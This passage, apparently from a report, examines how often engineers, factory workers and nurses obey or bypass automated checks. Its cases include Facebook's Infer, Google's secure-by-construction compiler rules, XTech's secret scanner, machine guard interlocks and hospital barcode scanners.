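Better analysis therefore cannot explain the difference, and chance is not a plausible explanation either, even though the list was short. If engineers had a 70% chance of fixing each issue, the probability that they would fix two or fewer out of 20 would be less than one in a million.

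Several things changed at once, though. The warnings arrived earlier, before the engineer had finished with the code. They also arrived while the engineer was already thinking about that code, whereas an engineer who gets a report about old code has to put other work aside and remember how it works. And they went to the person who had just written the code. A nightly report can easily go to someone who has never worked on the faulty part, and the person who caused the problem may have left the company.

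Facebook's engineers mentioned the effort of switching between tasks and the relevance of the reports. Facebook's *Fix Fast* reports that when a task passed through three or more people before anyone resolved it, close to half the total time went on finding the right owner. Facebook later added a button for saying "I'm not the right owner", which sends the task to the next most likely candidate.

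The comparison did not control for differences between the bugs. The nightly run covered the whole app, including code that people had been using for some time, while the comments normally covered only problems that a change had introduced. The survivor effect may therefore apply here too, leaving milder bugs on the list than in the comments. Repairing old code is also riskier, because the code already works for most users.

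The comparison also did not separate the effect of the automated check from that of the human reviewer. A colleague reading the change can see the tool's comment and ask why the engineer has not dealt with it, but a task in someone's backlog attracts less attention. Some of the rise to 70% may be due to this pressure from colleagues. A better experiment would use only new bugs, show a random half of the warnings during review, and send the other half to the same engineers a week later. The kind of bug and its owner would then be the same in both groups, and only the timing and setting would differ.

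Even so, Infer's record shows that a tool's fix rate depends on where it is used. Someone might have concluded from the first trial alone that engineers ignore static analysis, or from the second alone that they mostly obey it.

A check with a lower fix rate is not necessarily less useful. Infer also looks for errors that occur when two parts of a program use the same data at the same time. Engineers fixed only about half of these but said they valued the reports because such errors are hard to track down.

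Facebook accepts more false alarms from security checks because a missed flaw can expose users' data. To show engineers outside the security team fewer of them, it lets Zoncolan, its tool for finding security flaws in the website's code, comment directly only on the kinds of flaw the tool identifies most reliably. Less certain warnings go to a security engineer on duty, who can block the change, and the rest go on a list for specialists, who sort out the false alarms. About 80% of Zoncolan's reports lead to action.

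### Code that engineers cannot write by accident

Static analysis of this kind looks for mistakes engineers have already made, and it always misses some. Google has tried to stop engineers from introducing certain security flaws in the first place.

Cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an attacker run code inside someone else's web page. Suppose a shop's search page displays the words the user searched for. If the page inserts those words without checking them, an attacker can create a link to the page that contains a small program in place of the search words. When a customer follows the link, the program runs as if the shop had written it, and it can read the customer's private information.

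Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design at Google*, argues that guidelines and training cannot reduce such flaws far enough, because an engineer working on a typical application has hundreds or thousands of chances to make the mistake and nobody avoids it every time.

*If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern) describes Google's alternative. The compiler reports an error if an engineer directly uses any of the browser functions that can run text as code. Engineers have to use replacements that accept only special types, such as `SafeHtml` for the content of a page. User input is ordinary text, which is a different type, so a program that tries to display it unchecked will not compile.

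An engineer can create a `SafeHtml` value with a template that inserts text safely or a function that removes anything dangerous. Fixed text that the engineer typed into the program also qualifies, because an attacker cannot change it. The compiler therefore only has to compare types, as compilers already do, rather than trace where each piece of text came from, which is very difficult in a large program.

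If none of these methods works, the engineer can ask a team of security experts for an exemption, so the automated check is in effect backed by a small review board. Over about four months from October 2018, the experts received fewer than eight requests a week on average. Google's engineers submitted roughly 10,000 changes a week that involved JavaScript, the main language of web pages, so fewer than one change in a thousand needed outside approval. Engineers have little reason to evade a board they meet so rarely, particularly if it can suggest another way to do what they want.

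### The fall in cross-site scripting

Outsiders reported ten flaws of the relevant kind in one Google product in the year before the team adopted these rules, two in the year it was adopting them, and one in the year after. These are small numbers from a single product, and if the year before adoption was unusually bad, some of the drop would have happened anyway.

The company-wide pattern is more convincing. From 2018, this kind of flaw made up a shrinking share of the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders reported to Google, and a growing share of the remaining cases came from old code that was exempt from the rules, even though there was less and less of it. A general improvement, such as safer browsers, should have helped old and new code alike.

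More recent figures are lower still. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) reports that hundreds of applications built on Google's secure frameworks together average less than one report of cross-site scripting a year. Google has used the same approach against SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, and has had no reports of that flaw for more than a decade in the hundreds of applications that use its secure database tools.

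The compiler is only part of the explanation. Google's *Secure by Design* lists about twenty protections in these frameworks, some of which can stop an attack in the user's browser even if unsafe code gets past the compiler. The figures also count only reported flaws, but Google has raised its rewards for reports and now runs many more applications, both of which would tend to increase the number reported.

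Engineers could still deliberately get around the rules. Wang and colleagues show a two-line trick that hides a dangerous operation from the compiler. Kern describes how a determined programmer could build a "trusted" database query out of untrusted text, one character at a time. Both papers dismiss this as a minor problem in practice, because such code looks so strange that a trusted engineer is unlikely to write it and a reviewer is unlikely to approve it. Neither paper gives a count of how often it happens. Kern says the system is meant to help well-intentioned developers avoid accidents and does not protect against malicious ones.

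Google says it has also sped up product launches by automating launch reviews for products that use the secure frameworks.

### Human review of every change

Google still requires human approval alongside these automated checks. An engineer who changes another team's code needs approval from one of the code's owners, and owners also need someone to review their own changes. If engineers generally avoided controls that depend on another person's approval, Google should have a serious problem with evasion. The company's accounts mention no such problem and describe review as a normal part of the work.

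Engineers accept peer review partly because it is enforced. Every change has to pass through a central review tool, and the deployment check described earlier can stop unreviewed code from running. But peer review is also easier to accept than a board's decision, because the reviewer usually knows the code and reads the actual change.

Human review also makes the automated checks more effective. Google's book mentions "peer pressure from reviewers" as a reason authors deal with warnings. Reviewers typically withhold approval until the author has addressed every comment, including the automated ones. A Tricorder comment may therefore look like a warning but work more like a block that the reviewer can override.

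Engineers' acceptance of code review does not prove that review catches mistakes. While preparing one new Error Prone check, Google found 31 cases of a faulty calculation in its existing code, even though the company tests its code and requires review. None of these accounts measures how carefully reviewers read or how often they approve a change without examining it.

### Conditions that other companies may lack

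Most accounts of these tools were written by the people who built them, who worked under unusually favourable conditions. Most Google engineers share one codebase and one build system, so a new compiler check reaches all of them at once, and a team cannot avoid it by choosing a different compiler. The build system also lets Google control which programs may use a risky component. Wang and colleagues list the shared code, the common build system, compulsory review and clear ownership as factors that make their method easier to adopt. Where each team chooses its own tools, a company would have to install the check many times, and a team could leave it out.

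Google and Facebook also avoid holding up engineers' work over mistakes in old code. Where Google cannot clean up all the existing code first, it exempts the old files and applies the rule to new ones. At the end of 2020, less than 1% of its more than one million JavaScript files were still exempt from the rules on cross-site scripting. Facebook removes a common cause of crashes in its Android apps one file at a time. Once engineers have fixed all the known problems of that type in a file, they mark it as clean, which blocks any change that would introduce a new one. Suddenly enforcing a rule on years of old code would block engineers' work because of other people's mistakes and give them a good reason to look for a bypass.

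Exemptions can let engineers avoid a check. Some Google teams have added their own tests that every change to their code must pass. Passing all of them would make large clean-up projects difficult, so some of the tests skip any change with "CLEANUP=" in its description. An engineer could misuse this label in the same way as a bank's "emergency" label. Google gives no figures on such misuse.

The most important limit is that the strictest checks cover only rules that software can check with almost no mistakes. A compiler can detect that two values are in the wrong order, but not whether a product should collect a certain kind of data or is ready to launch. Google moves less clear-cut problems into code review, and Facebook sends uncertain security warnings to a specialist. Engineers therefore rarely have a good reason to break the rules the compiler enforces, which helps explain why they accept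 them. A review board usually handles the remaining questions, on which people can reasonably disagree. Its record would probably look worse than a compiler's even if engineers had no objection to boards as such.

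## A secret scanner that developers bypassed half the time

Engineers at Google have little choice but to fix code that fails a compiler check. A secret scanner, which looks for passwords and keys in code, also stops developers' work, but they can usually bypass it. At one large software company, they did so about half the time.

### How passwords end up in shared code

Programs often need a password or access key to use another system. A shop's website, for example, needs one to open the customer database and another to charge a card. Programmers call these credentials "secrets" and are supposed to keep them in protected storage, separate from the code. Typing a secret straight into the code is quicker, but then anyone who can read the code can use the secret.

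*Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023) describes a leak at Toyota. In 2017 someone published code on GitHub containing a credential for one of the company's data servers. Toyota took more than five years to invalidate the credential, which put the accounts of 296,019 customers at risk. Of the 109 developers whom Krause and colleagues surveyed, 30.3% had experienced a leak in their own projects. The sample is too unusual to give a rate for all developers, since 50 were freelancers paid to take part and the other 59 came from 5,310 GitHub users invited to the survey.

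A secret, such as a password, is hard to remove once it has reached shared code. Most programmers store their code with Git, which keeps every earlier version. If one commit adds a password and the next deletes it, anyone with access can still read the password in the first commit. To repair the leak completely, programmers have to purge the password from the history, invalidate it and give a new one to every program that uses it. A scanner can prevent most of this work by catching the secret during the push, when a programmer sends new commits to the shared repository.

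### Four ways to respond to a warning

*Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) is a study of a scanner at XTech, a pseudonym for an American software company with more than a thousand developers. XTech funded the work, and two of the authors were research interns there. The scanner checked nearly every push. If it found text that looked like a secret, it rejected the push and showed an error message. The developer could then respond in one of four ways.

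| Response | What the developer does | Share of warnings | Average attempts to push after the first warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Takes the secret out of the code and its history | 26.2% | 6.6 |
| Abandon | Leaves the file out, or stops work on that version of the code | 22.4% | 2.5 |
| One-time bypass | Adds a special phrase to the message that describes the commit | 44.2% | 2.6 |
| Permanent bypass | Marks the text as exempt, so that the scanner ignores it from then on | 7.2% | 0.6 |

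In the year to May 2020, XTech's developers made 18 million pushes and dealt with about 142,000 warnings, or one for every 127 pushes. They bypassed the scanner in 51.4% of cases and kept the suspicious text out of the shared code in the rest. Because warnings were rare, the bypasses amounted to only about 0.4% of all pushes.

The 48.6% includes false alarms, so some of these developers may have reworded harmless text just to satisfy the scanner. It also includes work that XTech's system counted as abandoned after three days without activity, and a developer could have moved the same secret somewhere else. The low number of attempts before a permanent bypass suggests that some of the developers who bypassed the scanner were conscientious. They ran it on their own computers, reviewed the false alarms and marked them as exempt before they pushed anything.

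### The effort of removing a secret

Removing a secret took 6.6 attempts on average, compared with 2.6 for a one-time bypass. The way Git stores history probably explains part of the difference. A developer who deletes a password in a new commit and pushes again gets the same warning, because the push still contains the old commit. One developer complained that the scanner kept flagging credentials that were no longer in the proposed change. Clearing the warning requires rewriting the earlier commits, a much less familiar job than editing a file.

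The averages exaggerate the typical difference because a few warnings took around 400 attempts. If 1% of removals had taken 400 attempts each, the other 99% would have averaged about 2.6, the same as one-time bypasses. Rahman and colleagues also found that the 95th percentile, the number of attempts that only 5% of cases exceed, was about twice as high for removals as for one-time bypasses, so these extreme cases don't explain the whole difference. Removing a secret sometimes took many attempts, even if most removals did not.

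### Who bypassed the scanner

Among XTech developers who received at least one warning, 20% accounted for 85% of the bypasses. They may have received more warnings rather than been more careless, because the figure doesn't show what share of their own warnings they bypassed. Someone who maintains login software will see far more password-like text than someone who designs icons, and so will have more occasions to use the bypass. Rahman and colleagues suggest this explanation, along with deadline pressure, old code and poor awareness of security, but did not test any of them.

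Warnings and bypasses also varied by file type. Configuration files, which hold a program's settings, made up 14.6% of the files scanned but 62.1% of those with warnings. Developers bypassed about 58% of warnings on files containing encryption keys and 45% of warnings on documents. Some of the key files may have been harmless, because developers can protect such a file with a password or create a key only for testing.

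### What the bypassers said

Rahman and colleagues sent a survey to 451 developers who had used the one-time bypass in the previous seven days, with a link to the text that had triggered the warning. They made the survey anonymous because some developers in a trial version had worried about being blamed. The 113 who replied gave these answers:

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| It was not a real credential | 50 (44%) |
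| It was already in the code before this change | 7 (6%) |
| It was real, and we have already removed it | 16 (14%) |
| It was real, and we intend to remove it | 9 (8%) |
| It was real, and we will not remove it | 16 (14%) |
| Another answer, in the developer's own words | 15 (13%) |

Half the respondents therefore considered the warning wrong or out of date. Many of these warnings were about dummy passwords for tests, or placeholders that the program would later replace with the real password. In one case, the scanner flagged code that checked whether a user's password began with a hyphen. But nobody verified the answers, and two of the 50 who said there was no real credential then described a real one used for testing.

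Another 41 respondents, or 36%, said the credential was real. Those who did not plan to remove it mostly thought it was unimportant, for example because it belonged to a prototype or protected nothing of value. Leaving such credentials in the code violated XTech's policy, which told developers to keep every real secret out regardless of perceived risk. The policy makes sense because an attacker who gets into an unimportant test machine may find further passwords there and work towards more valuable systems.

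Developers may also worry less about code that outsiders can't see. Internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, according to figures SecurityBrief UK reports from GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanners. An employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, can still read those secrets.

The developers who planned to remove the credential later had more practical reasons for the delay. The most common was not knowing which tool to use instead. Others cited deadlines or the difficulty of the repair, and two said immediate removal would break other teams' services. These developers agreed with the rule but found it too difficult or disruptive to follow immediately, as the compliance budget would predict.

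Several respondents also praised the scanner they had just bypassed. Seven asked XTech to add a way to permanently exempt harmless text, although the scanner already had one. XTech could have helped them by mentioning the feature in the error message.

### How many real secrets got through

In an estimated 18–19% of all warnings, or roughly 26,000 in the year, the scanner found a real secret and the developer stored it anyway. This estimate comes from multiplying the share of warnings that developers bypassed (51.4%) by the share of survey respondents who said the credential was real (36%).

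The calculation assumes that the respondents' answers represent all bypasses. This is doubtful for several reasons:

- The survey covered only one-time bypasses. If none of the permanent bypasses involved a real secret, the estimate falls to 16%.
- Four of the 15 respondents who answered in their own words seem to have had a reason other than a faulty warning. If all four had stored real secrets, the estimate rises to 20%.
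- Three quarters of the developers did not reply. Those who had stored a real password had more reason to keep quiet, which would make the estimate too low.
- Each respondent described a single bypass, but a minority of developers made most of them. If this minority mainly dealt with false alarms, the estimate is too high.

Rahman and colleagues give a much more favourable figure, concluding that 7.2% of warnings needed further action, because they count only the 14% of respondents who would not remove a real credential. They say that in the other 92.8% the developer kept the text out, bypassed a false alarm, or had removed or would remove the secret. Their figure relies on developers' statements about future repairs and leaves out secrets that colleagues could read for a while. The 18–19% is a better estimate of how often secrets got past the scanner, while the 7.2% is a better estimate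 of how often they would have stayed in the code if nobody had checked again.

### Scanning again later

XTech scanned again during code review and when its servers built the program, and a central system regularly scanned all developers' changes. These scans could stop a build or create a repair task for the team responsible. The team then had to invalidate and replace any real secret within a period set by the project's security experts.

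The bypass rate is much less alarming given that later scans could find the secrets that got past the block. Developers overrode the block half the time, often to store a real password, so it would look like a failure if it were the only check. As the first of several scans, it kept some secrets out with little effort. The bypass was also useful because, without it, the scanner would have held up legitimate work about 37,000 times in the year, if the survey is representative.

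However, Rahman and colleagues did not study the later scans, so it is unclear how many of the stored secrets those scans found or how quickly. Anyone with access to the repository could use a secret in the meantime.

Developers may also take each check less seriously if they expect another to catch their mistakes. In *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 practitioners about security scanners. The practitioners used scanners to find flaws that human reviewers miss, but worried little about the scanners' own shortcomings because they expected human reviewers to find whatever the scanners missed.

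A later scan can create a lot of work. Several years ago, GitHub scanned its more than 15,000 internal repositories and received over 20,000 alerts. About 18,000 came from five repositories and were all for inactive secrets, mostly realistic fakes that GitHub uses to test its scanner. The security team closed those alerts within days, but the remaining 2,000 or so took much longer. The team could check whether a key still worked by sending a harmless request with it. It then had to find someone who could replace the key, which was difficult because some repositories had no clear owner.

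The team cleared the list in nine months. It first turned on push protection everywhere and didn't let teams opt out, so that new secrets would not replace the old ones. It also made removing secrets one of the standards GitHub used to judge its engineering teams. GitHub advises other companies that "when leadership watches the dashboards, teams find time to fix things." A later scan can therefore make up for an easy bypass, but only if somebody has to act on its results.

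### Bypasses on GitHub and GitLab

XTech's bypass rate may not be typical. The obvious comparison is with GitHub's push protection, which many more developers encounter, but GitHub does not appear to have published a bypass rate for all its users. *Push protection metrics* explains that each organisation can see how many pushes the tool blocked, how many blocks its own developers bypassed and their reasons.

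Other figures from GitHub cannot fill the gap. GitHub says that more than 39 million secrets leaked on its service in 2024 and that push protection blocks several every minute. Even ten a minute would be only about five million a year, so most of the leaked secrets must have reached GitHub without being blocked at all, rather than through a bypass.

Push protection differs from XTech's scanner in ways that should make developers bypass it less. According to GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023), it blocks only the types of secret it can recognise with few false alarms. To bypass it, a developer also has to choose a reason, such as that the secret is a false alarm, is only for testing or will be fixed later.

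Developers can game the check through the reason they give for a bypass. If they say they will fix the secret later, GitHub creates an open alert, which stays on the security team's list. If they call it a test value or a false alarm, GitHub creates the alert already closed. Before July 2022, choosing either of those last two reasons also stopped GitHub from emailing administrators about the bypass, as *Secret scanning admins now receive emails when contributors bypass a push protection block* (2022) explains. A developer who wanted to avoid questions about a real key could have called it a test value. GitHub then began sending the email regardless of the reason given.

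GitLab, a rival service, makes the bypass just as easy. Its *Secret push protection* says a developer can skip the scan by adding a short option to the push command. GitLab records who skipped the scan, when and for which project, and scans the commits afterwards if the team has turned on a second tool. Like XTech, it relies on records and later scans to limit the damage.

### Warnings that developers switch off

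Developers can also tell a static analysis tool to stop showing a warning, an option much like XTech's permanent bypass. Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, looked for such instructions in 1,425 open-source Java projects that used FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs. They found 168 projects with instructions in separate settings files and 91 with instructions in the code itself. Both counts include the 20 projects that used both methods, so about 17% of the projects suppressed at least one warning.

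The other 83% may not have fixed everything, since a developer can often ignore a FindBugs warning without leaving a trace. Suppressing a warning takes a little effort, and developers usually limited the suppression to one part of the program. Only about 9% of suppressions applied to a whole project.

Liargkovas and colleagues then examined 708 suppressions and judged the reason for each from the code. Only 4–5% of the suppressed warnings were strictly false alarms, where the tool had misidentified the problem. Another 61–68% were correct but gave the developer no good reason to change the code, for example because it was test code or another program had generated it. The remaining 27–34% pointed to real problems that the developers had postponed or never fixed.

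Google counts a warning as a false alarm if the developer takes no useful action. By that standard, all of the suppressed warnings were false alarms, so it is misleading to say that only one in twenty was. About two thirds or more of the suppressions seem reasonable, and the rest resemble the cases at XTech where developers stored real credentials. The percentages for the Java code and for XTech aren't directly comparable, because the researchers judged the Java code, while XTech's developers judged their own decisions.

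### Evading a scan to get approval

Overriding a scanner is different from deceiving it. Some of the practitioners Ami and colleagues interviewed had tried to evade security scans or had seen colleagues try. One said a member of their six-person team would do it. Another described "extreme pressure" to get past the scans because the security team would not otherwise approve the work, and said it had happened once.

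The second account is ambiguous, because the developer also mentioned working late to fix the problems the scans found. If the team did evade the scans, the evasion involved both an automated check and a human approval. The security team relied on the scan results, so the developers could get its approval by changing the results instead of the software.

In a third case, a developer of car sensors said that managers chose not to use the company's two analysis tools on a change because it was only a "minor fix". The tools could have found a flaw in the change that cost the company a couple of million. As with the "no impact" label at Optus, the description of the change determined how much scrutiny it received.

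Most of the interviewees thought that evasion was realistic but unlikely to do serious harm where they worked, because of company rules and code review. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common evasion is, but they cast doubt on Google's practice of letting developers decide which warnings count as false alarms. The interviewees generally opposed this, partly because a developer may dismiss a new warning that resembles an old, harmless one. XTech's survey supports them, since some of the warnings that developers bypassed there were about real passwords. A company that treated every bypass as a sign of a bad warning would have counted those correct warnings as mistakes.

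Teams can avoid continuous integration tests in similar ways. *Automating Static Code Analysis Through CI/CD Pipeline Integration* (Wadhams, Reinhold and Izurieta, 2024) recommends a "quality gate" that stops the pipeline when a scan finds a serious flaw. But many services let a developer skip the whole pipeline by putting a phrase such as "skip ci" in the commit message, much like XTech's one-time bypass. Teams can also leave a test failing for weeks if nothing prevents them from merging new code. Counting skipped or failing runs would be a poor way to measure evasion, because developers have good reason to skip the tests after correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation, and a failing test may mean the check has found a fault.

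### Why developers obeyed this check less

XTech's scanner interrupted developers while they were still working on the code, as Infer did when Facebook's engineers fixed more than 70% of its reports. Timing therefore cannot explain why XTech's developers bypassed so many warnings. Other differences between the scanner and the checks that engineers usually obey seem more important.

One is accuracy. About half of XTech's bypassers thought the warning was wrong or out of date, which Google would not tolerate in a compiler error. But even if XTech had eliminated every false alarm and developers had treated the remaining warnings as before, they would still have bypassed more than a quarter of them, because many bypassers knew the credential was real.

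The work of fixing the problem would still have put developers off. Google's compiler errors are easy to fix, but a developer at XTech might have had to rewrite the Git history, learn to use a secret store and coordinate with other teams. Rahman and colleagues recommend scanning earlier, while the developer is writing or committing code. If the scanner caught a password before it entered the history, the developer would have no old commits to rewrite. The program would still need to get the password from somewhere, so XTech would also have to make its secret store easy to use.

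The bypass, by contrast, required only typing a short phrase. One respondent suggested requiring a manager's approval, much like GitHub's delegated bypass. At XTech's bypass rate, managers would have received about 200 requests a day, roughly half for harmless text, whereas Google's security experts had only a handful of exemption requests a week. With so many requests, XTech's managers would probably have started to approve them without reading them, so the company would have needed to reduce the false alarms first.

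XTech's study did not vary accuracy, the effort of complying and ease of bypass separately, so it cannot show which mattered most. An easy bypass matters less if a later scan can find the secret before anyone misuses it. A company may have days to replace a password stored in a private repository, but according to GitHub, attackers typically exploit a secret exposed in a public one within seconds. A later scan would come too late, so the case for a block that developers cannot override is much stronger for public repositories.

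## Machine guards in factories and barcode scanners in hospitals

Factory and hospital workers often bypass checks that protect their own hands or a patient's life, usually because the checks get in the way of the work. They do so even though the harm can be permanent, such as a lost finger or a fatal dose of a drug, whereas a company can usually replace a password that gets past a secret scanner.

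### How an interlock works

A guard is a physical barrier, such as a fence or a door, between workers and a machine's moving parts. Workers have to open some guards to load material or clear a jam, so manufacturers fit these with an interlock, a switch that stops the dangerous movement when the door opens and prevents a restart until it closes. In one common design, a metal tongue on the door slides into a switch on the frame. If the machine takes time to slow down, a lock can hold the door shut until the movement stops. Some protective devices need no barrier, such as a light curtain, which stops the machine when a hand interrupts one of its beams.

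Designers intend an interlock to be a hard block that stops a machine from running while its door is open. But an operator can leave in the switch a spare tongue, the metal key normally fixed to the door, and the machine will run anyway. Other operators wire around the switch or remove it. These are all forms of gaming, because the control circuit registers the door as closed while the operator reaches through it.

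### Where the 37% figure comes from

In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) studied how common bypassing was in German metalworking companies. They worked for the country's statutory accident insurers, whose umbrella organisation is now called DGUV. Writers usually cite the study for the 37% of protective devices that workers had supposedly bypassed.

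That figure is the average opinion of 940 people. About 65% of them were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were managers and other employees attending training courses. DGUV asked them what percentage of devices they thought workers had bypassed permanently and what percentage temporarily. The answers added up to just under 37%. Nobody counted the devices, because a full count would have meant inspecting about 133,000 companies.

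Inspectors see the aftermath of accidents, so they may overestimate the problem. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower average estimate, just under a third, though they may have been reluctant to think badly of their own workplaces. Later accounts often leave out this uncertainty. *Machine safety* (2012), a KANBrief article on German safety standards, presents the 37% as something the study had "shown".

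A later DGUV survey, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the later survey covered all industries and asked about machines rather than individual devices. The estimate for woodworking and metalworking companies was 39.6%, but that does not prove bypassing had increased, because a machine with five devices counts as bypassed if workers have disabled only one of them. Among respondents, 57.3% thought bypassing had declined over the previous ten years, and 18.5% thought it had increased.

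### What operators gained

To learn why people bypassed guards, Apfeld and colleagues examined particular machines. Inspectors on routine visits filled in a longer questionnaire, ideally with the operator's help, whenever they found a bypassed device or an employee pointed one out. The 202 completed questionnaires give a good picture of the reasons for bypassing, but they cannot show how common it was, because every machine in the sample had a bypassed device.

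About a quarter of the operators said the bypass made the work faster or more productive. A similar share wanted a better view of the process, which matters when an operator setting up a milling machine needs to see exactly where the tool meets the metal. Smaller groups mentioned clearing faults or setting up the machine more quickly. In more than 9% of cases, the job required the bypass. The machine's design was often the cause. Where workers had bypassed a device for set-up or automatic running, 30–40% of the machines had no safe way to do the task with the device working.

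Bypassing was also easy. It took 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of cases needed no specially made or purchased tool or key. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own technicians had shown the company how to do it, and in ten the means of bypassing came with the machine. Of the machines, 58% dated from 1995 or later, so most were not old machines with crude protection.

On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), the operators rated the danger from the bypass at 2.53 on average, while the safety experts rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues treat the experts' rating as roughly correct and explain the difference by experience. Operators who have worked past an open guard many times without injury conclude that it is safe. The experts may exaggerate the danger, but the machines in the sample had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses. The bypass did not necessarily cause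 all of these.

Workers appear to bypass safety devices less often when the devices do not obstruct them. In the 2020–2022 survey, 45.4% of respondents said workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 14.9% said the same of light barriers and similar devices. DGUV attributes the difference to how much each type hinders the work. But a light barrier cannot always replace a door, because it does not stop metal that flies out of the machine.

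### From stronger switches to weaker incentives

When Apfeld and colleagues did their study, the European standard for interlocks, EN 1088, concentrated on making them difficult to bypass. An operator should not be able to bypass one by hand or with a readily available object, such as a coin, a key or a piece of sheet metal. A draft amendment in 2005 added spare tongues and ordinary tools, such as screwdrivers and pliers, to the list of objects. Such rules make bypassing harder, but an operator who can't see the workpiece still has a reason to do it.

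ISO 14119, which replaced EN 1088 in 2013, also requires designers to consider why someone would want to bypass the interlock. They must first try to remove the reason, for example by adding a set-up mode in which the machine runs slowly with the guard open. If an incentive remains, they must add obstacles, such as a switch that accepts only its own coded tongue or one mounted out of reach. EU machinery law has the same two aims. According to extracts published by IBF Solutions, a company that advises manufacturers, guards must not be easy to bypass and must obstruct the view of the process as little as possible. Where possible, workers should be able to change tools and do maintenance without removing the guards.

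Nobody measured bypassing in the same way before and after these rules, so it is unclear how much they have reduced it. They have not removed the old incentives. In the 2020–2022 survey, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults as a task for which workers most often bypassed safeguards, and just over half named set-up and repair. Factories keep machines for many years, so some of the machines in use probably predated the newer standard. Buyers can also do more. DGUV found that 22.6% of respondents' companies did not consider bypassing when they bought machines.

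### Barcode scanners on hospital wards

Hospitals use barcodes to stop nurses from giving a patient the wrong drug. The nurse scans the drug's package and the patient's wristband, and software compares both with the patient's electronic medication record. If something doesn't match, the software alerts the nurse, who can correct the mistake or override the alert and record a reason. Nurses can also override the scan if a barcode doesn't work.

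Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how nurses used barcode scanners when giving medication at five American hospitals. They followed nurses on their rounds, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the scanners and analysed records of overrides. They identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the wristband. In another, staff recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they did a step in an unauthorised way. The table gives four examples.

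| Workaround | A reason for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a copy of the patient's barcode kept on a doorframe, a clipboard or the nurse's belt | The wristband is damaged or missing, or the patient is asleep | The copy belongs to another patient |
| Scanning one package several times for a dose of several tablets | Scanning every package takes longer | Another package contains a different drug or strength |
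| Recording the dose before the patient swallows it | The software asks for the record straight after the scan | The patient refuses the drug, but the record shows it as taken |
| Muting the alarm | The sound may disturb patients | The nurse doesn't hear a warning |

Koppel and colleagues linked these workarounds to 31 probable causes, including dead batteries, poor wireless coverage, too few staff, drugs that arrived without a barcode, and barcodes covered by hospital labels reminding nurses to scan them.

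In one workaround, nurses scanned drugs in the corridor because the scanner worked with a computer on a cart that did not fit into some patients' rooms or had to stay plugged into a corridor socket. They then carried the drugs and the scanner into the room and scanned the patient's wristband. If the drugs were for somebody else, the warning appeared on the computer in the corridor, where the nurse could not see it, and the patient could receive another person's medicine. Reminding nurses to scan would not have helped, because they were already completing both scans. The hospital needed smaller carts or a warning that worked at the bedside.

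### What the override log misses

Four of the hospitals supplied records for December 2005. Nurses overrode the check on the drug for 10.3% of about 308,000 doses, and the check on the patient in 4.2% of about 142,000 cases. The recorded reason was a barcode that would not scan for more than three quarters of the drug overrides, and a missing or unreadable wristband for 60% of the patient overrides. Most of these overrides seem to have been responses to faulty equipment or labels, although the nurses chose the reasons themselves and nobody checked them.

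These percentages do not show how often nurses used workarounds. If a nurse scans a copy of a patient's wristband on a doorframe, the computer records a successful scan, and only someone watching the nurse would notice the workaround.

Observers watched nurses in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew they were being observed but not exactly what the observers were recording. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 drug administrations (62.7%). The most common type was a departure from the basic procedure, such as not scanning at all. The Dutch figure is not directly comparable with the American log, because it comes from other hospitals a decade later and includes more kinds of behaviour. Still, it suggests that a hospital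 relying on its override log could badly underestimate how often nurses use workarounds.

The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with at least six patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer. If half the administrations on the better-staffed wards involved a workaround, about 85% would on the others. This is what the compliance budget would predict, since busy nurses have less time for extra steps. But the four hospitals differed in average staffing and software, so some of the apparent effect of staffing may have come from other differences between them.

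In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018), van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues analyzed the same observations and found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when a nurse used a workaround. This suggests that workarounds may be harmful, but it doesn't prove that they caused the errors. Most of the errors (78%) were omissions, in which the patient did not get a prescribed drug, and a rushed nurse may be more likely both to skip a scan and to forget a dose.

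The scanners were still useful. Koppel and colleagues reported that in one year, nurses at the four hospitals that had supplied override logs changed what they were doing after 23,828 alerts about the wrong drug or patient. That was nearly four for every 1,000 scans.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospital software runs a similar check when doctors prescribe, displaying a warning if a new drug may react badly with one the patient already takes. The doctor can usually override it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined results from earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

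Doctors may be right to override an alert, so a high override rate alone does not establish alert fatigue, the explanation people often give. Clinicians with alert fatigue have seen so many irrelevant warnings that they begin to ignore important ones too. Across studies, researchers judged from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate, so the studies do not support a general conclusion about whether doctors override too much.

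Doctors can override an alert and still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode about 92% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. In a third of these cases, they said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27% that they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did so, these alerts would not count as effective false positives in Google's sense. But the log does not show whether they did so or just clicked the most convenient reason, in which case the alert achieved nothing.

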